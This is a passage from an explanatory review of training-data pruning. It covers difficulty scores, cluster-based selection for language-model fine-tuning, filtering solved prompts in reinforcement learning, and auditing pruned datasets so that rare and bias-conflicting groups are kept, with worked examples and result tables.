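The subsets contained 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. With half the data or less, nearly all methods came close to the accuracy of full training, so these datasets contain many examples that a model can do without. But random selection was always competitive and often the best. Among the difficulty scores, variability worked best on Social IQa and VoG on the other two datasets, for both models. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know in advance which score to use, and random selection doesn't require computing one.

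Pandia and colleagues suspect that difficulty scores fail here because fine-tuning a language model is more like general language modeling than like classification. A classifier may need only the examples that show where the boundary between the classes is, while a language model has to keep broader abilities. I doubt this explanation for the three question sets, because the evaluation checks only whether the first token of the model's response matches the correct option, which is close to ordinary classification. Difficulty scores have also failed with actual classifiers. According to Tayaranian and colleagues, Fayyaz and colleagues found that randomly pruning BERT's training data beat EL2N whenever less than 70% of the data remained.

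The experiment didn't include forgetting counts, and it didn't test keeping easy or intermediate examples, which Sorscher and colleagues recommend when data is scarce.

### Measuring coverage

Another possible reason is that the hardest examples resemble each other and leave out whole regions of the data, as researchers had already seen in image classification. To measure this, Pandia and colleagues run every training example through the model before fine-tuning and save its last hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text. They use the k-means algorithm to group these lists into k clusters of similar examples, then compare P, the share of the full dataset in each cluster, with Q, the share of the subset in each cluster.

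The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let M be the average of P and Q. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where the sums run over the clusters. It is 0 if the shares are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose there are only two clusters, with 80% of the data in cluster A and 20% in cluster B. If a difficulty score picks a subset with 40% from A and 60% from B, then M is 60% and 40%. The first sum is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092, the second is about 0.081, and half of each gives 0.086. The table compares this with other subsets:

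| Subset | From cluster A | From cluster B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random sample | 78% | 22% | 0.0003 |
| Equal numbers from each cluster | 50% | 50% | 0.051 |
| Mostly hard examples | 40% | 60% | 0.086 |
| Only cluster B | 0% | 100% | 0.42 |

The result depends on the number of clusters, k, so Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many values of k and ten random seeds. Random subsets had the lowest divergence for both models and all three datasets, at every subset size. This is expected, because a random sample tends to have the same proportions as its source data.

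The measure defines coverage narrowly. It would give a perfect score to a subset with the right number of examples from each cluster even if they were all near-copies of each other. It also penalizes deliberately including extra examples from a small cluster.

### Does better coverage cause higher accuracy?

Pandia and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy for each combination of model and dataset. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that matched the full dataset more closely tended to have higher accuracy.

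However, each correlation combines subsets of all sizes. A larger subset usually has a lower divergence, because it contains more of the original data, and it gives the model more to learn from. Suppose subsets with 1%, 10% and 50% of the data had divergences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training on them gave accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%. The rank correlation would be −1 even if the whole improvement came from having more examples. Correlations calculated separately for each size would be more informative.

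A subset of the hardest examples has poor coverage, but it also has more wrong labels and confusing questions than a random one, and either problem could reduce accuracy. Pandia and colleagues helped to separate the two effects by taking one example from every cluster, either at random or by highest perplexity. Choosing the hardest examples worked no better than choosing at random, and it sometimes reduced accuracy in small subsets. They take this as a sign that coverage was responsible for the good results. It also suggests that hard examples can do harm even when every cluster is represented.

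Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation. A direct test would compare subsets with the same size and mix of difficulty but different shares from each cluster.

### Taking one example from each cluster

The random choice from each cluster is also the method that Pandia and colleagues propose. To select 500 examples, they sort the data into 500 clusters and pick one from each. This requires one pass of the model over the data plus the clustering, but no extra training.

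This method mainly spreads the subset out, which isn't quite the same as minimizing the divergence. With two clusters, it would take equal numbers from both, which gives 0.051 in the table above. With hundreds of clusters, k-means puts more of them where examples are dense, so common kinds of input still get more places in the subset, but unusual examples probably get more than their proportional share.

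On the three question sets, it did about as well as random selection and only occasionally better. Its accuracy rose more steadily as the subset grew, and training on 25% of the data gave results similar to training on all of it. D², a method that combines difficulty with diversity, did badly on small subsets of CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA.

The method had more to offer on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers from many domains. Pandia and colleagues took 50,000 examples from it, fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets, and tested it on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The table shows the scores in percent:

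| Test (score with all 50,000) | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (62.2) | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| | Variability | 61.6 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| | One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| BBH (48.5) | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| | Variability | 7.5 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| | One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
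| HumanEval (45.9) | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| | Variability | 14.9 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| | One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Taking one example per cluster scored highest of the six methods in 10 of the 15 comparisons. This is a good result, but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the method outperformed all the others on this dataset. The method's average advantage over random selection was less than 1 point on each test. Random selection scored 5 points lower on HumanEval with 10% of the data than with 5%, which gives an idea of how noisy these results are.

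The table also shows that choosing 1% of the data by variability led to very bad results on BBH, and choosing it by perplexity was nearly as bad, with a score of 11.5%. Perhaps the models no longer gave their answers in the form the test expects. None of the subsets came near the full dataset on HumanEval, so anyone who concluded from MMLU and BBH alone that 5% of the data is enough would lose a good part of the model's programming ability.

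For data from a single domain, I would therefore start with a random subset and use a more complicated method only if it beats the random subset. For a mixture of domains, it is worth trying one example from each cluster and testing each important ability separately.

### Prompts that give no signal in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model trains on its own answers. The developer provides prompts, such as math problems with known solutions. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely.

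A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, write the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, as

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

If six of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the prompt doesn't contribute to the update. The same happens if all eight are wrong. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the advantages in such a group remain zero.)

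A prompt is therefore useful only when its group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves it with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. This gives:

| Chance of solving the prompt | Mixed group with 8 answers | Mixed group with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
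| 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The method of Tayaranian and colleagues is similar, since it keeps examples with mixed results over six runs. The formula also suggests why their subsets got smaller with fewer runs. If the model has a 90% chance of getting an example right throughout a run, the example has a 47% chance of mixed results in six runs but only an 18% chance in two.

### What dropping solved prompts achieves

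*DAPO* (2025), a training method, discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without replacement, the useful part of each batch would have shrunk, because the share of prompts that the model always solved grew during training. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the method's five changes, but the step was added last and might have helped less without the others.

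The main drawback is that the model has to generate more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, used the same technique and generated up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts will usually produce eight wrong answers and be discarded, although it may be just what the model needs to learn next. *Reinforce-Ada* instead generates more answers for such prompts.

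Khatri and colleagues tested a more permanent kind of pruning. Once the model had solved a prompt in at least 90% of its attempts, they removed that prompt from all later epochs. In a first comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy at which training seemed to be leveling off. But removing the rule from their final recipe, which combined it with several other improvements, hardly changed that accuracy. Most such changes mainly affected how much computation the model needed to reach it.

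Khatri and colleagues' cutoff also removes some prompts that still provide a training signal. They sampled answers in groups of 16, and if each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, 81% of groups contain at least one wrong answer. The rule makes sense if prompts that have become easy stay easy, which is the justification they give.

### Do solved prompts stay solved?

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, doubt that solved prompts stay solved. Training on a solved prompt can't correct the model, but updates on other prompts can still make the model forget how to solve it. This resembles the forgetting events of Toneva and colleagues, which the paper cites.

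They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and returned to prompts for which all eight answers had been right. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews, or 21%, at least one of the new answers was wrong. This doesn't prove that the model had forgotten anything, because a model with a constant 97% chance of solving a prompt would still give at least one wrong answer in 22% of groups of eight.

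A controlled comparison is more convincing because chance would affect both versions of the model equally. Both started from the same saved model, and the same solved prompts were reviewed immediately in one version and after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps in the other. The longer the delay, the further the second version fell behind the first in the share of these prompts that it solved 16 times out of 16.

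ReMind keeps a queue of solved prompts and puts some of them back into every fifth batch, so that reviews make up about 2% of all prompts. Prompts with a wrong answer go back into the queue. Adding ReMind raised average accuracy on eight tests from 60.25% to 64.06% with GRPO, and from 61.02% to 64.46% with DAPO. Much of this gain probably comes from repetition in general, because reviewing random earlier prompts raised accuracy with GRPO to 62.92%.

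Models also lose abilities during reinforcement learning for reasons other than the missing signal. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the correct answers from several training runs and fine-tuned new copies of the models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings, even when they included answers from groups that were entirely correct, so that those prompts were no longer missing from training. Mixing earlier correct answers into reinforcement learning reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. On math problems, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 34.4% to 41.3%.

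Leaving a solved prompt out of the current update therefore seems reasonable, but deleting it permanently seems risky, especially after a single group of correct answers. Rechecking solved prompts occasionally takes little extra computation. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, this took 0.3 of 12.7 hours.

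## Checking whether the smaller set keeps rare but important cases

A pruned dataset can give nearly the same average accuracy as the full one even if it has lost every example of some important kind of input. Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose a training set has 20 scans of a rare eye disease, and a random 10% of the data is kept. On average, 2 of the scans remain. Each scan has a 90% chance of being removed, so the chance of losing all of them is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the chance of keeping at most one is 39%. With 50 diseases this rare, about six would disappear from the dataset. A disease would need at least 44 scans for the chance of losing it to fall below 1%.

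*Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) tests subsets of a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Random subsets of 200 images covered 9 of the 10 classes, and accuracy on the rare classes was 42.0%. With 20 images from every class, also 200 images in total, it was 94.0%. Random subsets of 400 images covered all 10 classes, but the smallest class had an average of only 2.6 images, and accuracy on the rare classes was 60.2%. So checking that every group is present isn't enough, because a group can still have too few examples.

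Pruning by difficulty makes the loss systematic. If the model finds all 20 scans hard, they will all be kept or all be removed, depending on whether the rule keeps the hardest or the easiest 10% of the data. But rare examples aren't always hard. In Daga and Ramu's retinal data, the network learned most images of the rarest disease and never forgot them, so a rule that keeps the images forgotten most often could drop them.

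### The bias level of a subset

Dharmasiri and colleagues studied how pruning affects groups defined by a label and a spurious feature. They define a dataset's bias level as the highest value of P(a|y)/P(a) across all classes y and spurious features a. The same ratio separated bias-aligned from bias-conflicting groups in Waterbirds.

Take an invented dataset with two classes of 500 images, each with 475 bias-aligned and 25 bias-conflicting images. Each background appears in 95% of one class and in half of all images, so the bias level is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Here is what happens if someone keeps 400 images, with both classes treated alike:

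| Images kept | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Bias level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 400, including every bias-conflicting one | 350 | 50 | 1.75 |
| 400 at random (on average) | 380 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 400, with no bias-conflicting ones | 400 | 0 | 2.0 |

The third row shows a weakness of the measure. Random pruning removes 30 of the 50 bias-conflicting images, but the bias level doesn't change, because it depends only on proportions.

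The bias level also depends on the balance between classes. It is 3.67 in the full Waterbirds training set but 1.87 in a random tenth with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, even though about 5% of waterbirds are pictured on land in both. It falls because water is the background in about a quarter of the images in the full set and half of those in the balanced one. Bias levels are therefore comparable only between subsets with the same class balance.

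### Ten datasets and five scores

Dharmasiri and colleagues used eight image datasets and two text datasets, all with known spurious features. They ranked the training examples by five scores. Three come from training a model on the data: EL2N, the forgetting count, and uncertainty, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. The other two use features from a pretrained network. One measures an example's distance from the nearest cluster center, and the other measures its distance from the center of its own class.

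For each score, they kept the hardest examples, the easiest, those closest to the median, or a sample from all levels of difficulty. They made the classes as equal in size as the data allowed. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so a model given 2% of the data was trained on each example 50 times as often as one given all of it.

First, they used average precision to test whether the scores pick out bias-conflicting examples. They went down the ranking from the hardest example, noted at each bias-conflicting one what share of the examples so far were bias-conflicting, and averaged these shares. A random ranking's average precision is about equal to the share of bias-conflicting examples in the dataset.

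Forgetting counts had an average precision of 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% by chance. On UrbanCars-C, where the spurious feature is another object in the picture, their average precision was 13.8%, compared with 5.0% by chance. On MetaShift it was 35.9%, compared with 30.4% by chance. That was hardly better than the 35.0% for distance from the class center, which the researchers consider an uninformative score on that dataset. EL2N and uncertainty were clearly better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison.

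A score that identifies bias-conflicting examples can be used to keep them or remove them, depending on whether one keeps the hardest or easiest examples. When researchers kept 10% of UrbanCars-C, the hardest examples by EL2N had a bias level of 1.54 and the easiest had 2.0, compared with 1.92 for a random subset. When they instead ranked the images by distance from the nearest cluster center, the bias level was 1.92 or 1.93 whichever end of the ranking they kept.

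### A less biased subset can give a worse model

The next table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of each dataset. The hard and easy subsets were selected by EL2N score. The last column is for a random subset with group sizes as equal as possible, which requires group labels.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | color | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
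| Waterbirds | background | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | background | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars-B | background | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| UrbanCars-C | another object | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars-A | background and object | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 50.4% |
| NICO-spurious | surroundings, such as grass | 44.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| CivilComments | mentions of groups | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
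| MNLI | negation words | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | gender | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest examples did better than random choice on six datasets and worse on three. Keeping the easiest did better only on CelebA, where the result was the reverse of that on Waterbirds.

The class balancing may explain the CelebA result. Only about 15% of the training images show blond people, which is too few to fill half of a 40% subset, so the balancing rule keeps all of them. Every 40% subset therefore contains the same 1,387 blond men, and the subsets differ only in which people without blond hair they include. The hardest of these probably include many with light hair. Training on them would make a model less likely to answer "blond", which would hurt accuracy on blond men. Average accuracy is consistent with this, at 94.9% for the hardest subset and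 88.0% for the easiest. So even when a subset keeps every example of a rare group, accuracy on that group can depend on what else the subset contains.

Keeping only the hardest examples often failed badly when the subset was very small. On Waterbirds, the hardest 10% of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 40.5% for a random subset, but the hardest 5% gave 31.9%, compared with 44.7% for random. On MetaShift, accuracy was already down to 11.4% with the hardest 10%, compared with 58.5% for random. The hardest subsets usually had the lowest bias levels, so better balance between groups had not made these models more robust.

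To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group, and so the bias level, and varied only the examples' difficulty. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, taking the hardest examples from each group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than taking random ones. As with BERT's forgettable examples, the hardest examples probably included too few ordinary ones to make up for the mislabeled and odd ones.

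They then left out the 3% of examples with the highest scores before choosing the hardest of the rest. This raised the bias level slightly but improved worst-group accuracy where the original rule had failed, such as with 2% and 5% of Waterbirds and 2% to 10% of MetaShift. However, this step is risky on a dataset with few bias-conflicting examples. If the 3% refers to the whole training set, it removes about 144 images from Waterbirds, which has only 240 bias-conflicting ones.

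Forgetting counts follow a similar pattern on Waterbirds. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the 10% of examples forgotten most often gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 52.3% for a random 10%. When they kept half of the data, choosing the most forgotten examples did better than choosing at random, with 73.4% compared with 68.8%.

When the spurious feature is unlabeled, Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest keeping the hardest examples and making the subset large enough to perform at least as well as a random one of the same size. Without labels for that feature, one can measure only average accuracy, and their results show that this can be higher even when accuracy on the worst group is lower. With 60% of CivilComments, training on the hardest examples gave higher average accuracy than training on a random subset (92.1% against 90.1%)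 but much lower worst-group accuracy (55.4% against 72.4%). The same happened on CelebA with 40% and 60% of the data.

### Coverage-centric selection

Instead of keeping one end of the ranking, one can sample from all of it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, proposed this procedure:

1. Score every example, for instance by its forgetting count.
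2. Remove a chosen share of the hardest examples, since many of them may have wrong labels.
3. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 intervals of equal width.
4. Start with the interval that has the fewest examples. Its quota is the number of places in the subset divided by the number of intervals. Take that many examples at random, or all of them if there are fewer.
5. Subtract these from the places available, and repeat with the next-smallest interval until none are left.

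Because the intervals have equal *width*, they can contain very different numbers of examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 100 places. The program first removes the hardest 100, and the other 900 fall into three intervals instead of 50. The smallest interval has 20 examples, fewer than its quota of 33, so all 20 stay. That leaves 80 places for the other two intervals, or 40 each:

| Difficulty | Examples | Coverage-centric | Random (on average) | Hardest first |
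|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| Medium | 180 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Hardest, removed in step 2 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, using forgetting counts. These are the average accuracies:

| Selection | 50% kept | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.4% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
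| Most forgotten | 95.3% | 90.6% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| Sampling by interval only | 95.1% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 59.4% |
| Removing the hardest only | 88.5% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| Both | 95.0% | 93.0% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

With 10% of the data, neither part alone did much better than random selection, but together they gained almost 7 points. On ImageNet, a version based on another difficulty score reached 57.4% with 10% of the images, compared with 52.3% for a random subset.

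The researchers attribute these results to better coverage, which they measure as the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image in the subset, using a trained network's features. A shorter distance means better coverage. With 10% of CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.631 for the most forgotten images, 0.589 for random ones and 0.592 for coverage-centric selection. This helps explain why the most forgotten images did so badly, but not why coverage-centric selection beat random selection. The average is also a poor measure of how well a subset covers rare cases, because common images dominate it.

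Step 2 is the main danger to rare cases because it removes the hardest examples before any are chosen for the subset. The share to remove has to be tuned, and the share that gives the best average accuracy rises as the subset gets smaller. For a subset with 10% of the data, it was 30% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

Spreading a subset over all levels of difficulty also doesn't guarantee that it covers every group. When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with 10% of the data was 52.8%, about the same as with random selection. With 70% of the data it was 70.7%, compared with 79.1% for random selection. But on Spawrious, a dataset of dogs on different backgrounds, the method beat random selection at every subset size they tested.

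### Giving difficult classes more places

Class labels are always available in classification, so a pruning method can at least protect whole classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) found that pruning methods often fail to do this. Dynamic uncertainty, which scores examples by how much the probability of the correct label varies, gave some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, but it removed entire classes when it kept only 10% of the data.

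Their own method, DRoP, first trains a model on all the data and measures its accuracy r on each class, using held-out examples. The share of a class to keep is proportional to its error rate:

share kept of class k = d × (1 − rₖ) / Z,

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Within each class, the program chooses examples at random.

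Suppose two classes have 500 examples each, and the model is right on 95% of one and 80% of the other. The error rates are 5% and 20%, so Z, their average here, is 12.5%. To keep half of the data, DRoP takes 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, or 100 and 400 examples. To keep 800 examples, the formula gives 640 for the harder class, which has only 500. DRoP then keeps all 500 and takes the other 300 from the easier class.

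A simple model shows why classes of unequal size can help. One class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the other on +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier separates them with a single threshold. When the classes are the same size, the threshold with the fewest errors is about −0.17, and the error rates are 4.8% for the narrower class and 12.1% for the wider one. If the wider class has twice as many examples, the best threshold moves to −0.33, and both error rates are 9.1%. The wider class's error rate therefore falls by 3 percentage points, but the average of the two rates rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

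In this model, it matters that examples are removed at random within each class. Removing the most typical examples instead, those close to −1 or +1, keeps all the misclassified examples near the threshold, so the best threshold doesn't move even if the narrower class loses more examples.

These are the results with half of each dataset:

| Selection | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, worst class | TinyImageNet, average | TinyImageNet, worst class |
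|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 70.0% | 35.8% | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| Random | 64.8% | 30.1% | 53.6% | 10.0% |
| Most forgotten | 65.2% | 34.0% | 48.1% | 9.5% |
| DRoP quotas, most forgotten in each class | 64.8% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 12.7% |
| DRoP quotas, random in each class | 63.7% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 20.0% |

TinyImageNet has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. When the images to keep were chosen at random within each class, accuracy on the worst class was higher than after training on all the data, but average accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points.

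Later tests gave mixed results. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared several methods, including DRoP, which it calls MetriQ, on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose largest group has 196,613 images and whose smallest has 381. With 10% of the data, DRoP had a worst-class accuracy of 65.1%, while drawing a new random 10% for every epoch gave at most 3.4%. On ImageNet, however, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was 0% even with half of the images, although its average accuracy was 71.8%. Coverage-centric selection had the same problem.

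The cause may be DRoP's formula, which keeps no examples from a class with no errors on the held-out examples, because 1 − r = 0 for that class. Hassan and colleagues used a pretrained network that was right on 84.5% of ImageNet, and with only 50 or so held-out images per class, it may well have made no mistakes on many classes. This would also explain why DRoP's average accuracy stayed between 70% and 72% whether they removed 50% or 90% of the images, because the same classes would be missing each time. A minimum number of examples per class, like the one Sorscher and colleagues used on ImageNet, would prevent any class from being removed entirely.

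DRoP can also set quotas for groups instead of classes. On Waterbirds, it clearly improved worst-group accuracy over other pruning methods, but setting a quota for waterbirds on land requires someone to label the backgrounds.

### An audit of a pruned dataset

None of these methods is reliable enough to use without checking the result. The following audit takes its steps mostly from the experiments above.

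1. **Name the groups that matter before pruning.** They may be classes, combinations of class and spurious feature, or rare cases in which a mistake would be costly. The definition has to be precise. Hassan and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% on Waterbirds without any pruning, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found. But their groups appear to be just landbirds and waterbirds, which would hide the failure on waterbirds on land.

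2. **Count each group before and after.** One should record the number of examples as well as the share, because random pruning can leave the shares alone and still reduce a group to two examples. If a group is small, the simplest remedy is to keep all of it. Keeping 20 scans in a dataset of 50,000 costs almost nothing.

3. **Train on random subsets of the same size, for the same number of steps.** If both models go through their data the same number of times, a model with 10% of the data gets only a tenth of the updates, so it may do badly just because it has trained too little. It helps to use several random subsets. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, drew 30 random subsets with 5% of CIFAR-10, and the worst of them gave 55.5% accuracy. The hardest 5% by EL2N gave 15.0%. On a set of retinal scans, random subsets of that size came within 1 point of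 the full data, while EL2N fell to 27.7%.

4. **Also train on all the data for fewer epochs.** If the aim is to save time, this is an alternative that doesn't remove any rare cases. At nearly equal cost on ImageNet, Liu and Han got 66.2% accuracy this way, 65.8% with a random subset balanced by class, and 64.1% with a more complicated selection method.

5. **Report every group's accuracy, and the worst one separately.** With 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone often moves the result by 6 points either way. The lowest of many such numbers will partly reflect bad luck, so one should compare the same group across models and repeat the training with new seeds. The worst-group results for NICO-spurious move in steps of 2 points, which suggests that they rest on about 50 test images.

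6. **Look for groups nobody has labeled.** One way is to collect the test examples that a model trained on all the data gets right and the pruned model gets wrong, and have a person read through them. Two models trained on all the data with different seeds will also disagree on some examples, which shows how many changes to expect by chance.

The last step can also include an automatic count of visual patterns. Zhang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers each correspond to a recognizable pattern, such as a branch or a type of plumage. Comparing each number's total over the full dataset with its total over the subset shows which patterns pruning has nearly removed.

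They use these sums to select images. Each pattern contributes log(1 + total) to a subset's score, so raising the total from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.1. This favors images with patterns that the subset still lacks. An image also scores higher if similar images in the full dataset share its patterns, which helps keep oddities from filling the subset but makes a truly isolated case less likely to be selected. With 10% of Waterbirds, this method gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, 16 points more than random selection, without any group labels.

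### What the audit cannot catch

Pretrained features can hide a rare group. Fazla and Hashemi looked at which Waterbirds images have similar features in a network trained on that dataset and in CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. In both, the most similar pairs tended to share a background even when the birds were very different. Clusters based on such features might therefore show that a subset covers every kind of background, but not that it has lost a rare bird. Cluster-based coverage measures for language-model data have the same problem, since texts may be close in topic but differ in an important detail.

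Guessing missing group labels has similar limits. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that clusters the images and gives each cluster the most common group label among its few labeled members. The guesses seemed less reliable on the more complex datasets.

Very rare groups are also hard to test. If the pruned model gets 20 out of 20 test examples from a group right, its true error rate on that group could still be as high as 14%. If the test set has no examples of the group, the results won't reveal even a complete failure. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, there may be many such groups, and together they can make up a substantial share of the inputs the model receives in use.

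A good audit result applies only to the model and training settings tested. Using the hardest 10% of Waterbirds by EL2N, Dharmasiri and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, while Fazla and Hashemi got 88.1%. Anyone who changes the network or the training settings should repeat the audit, and should keep the removed examples in case the new model needs them.
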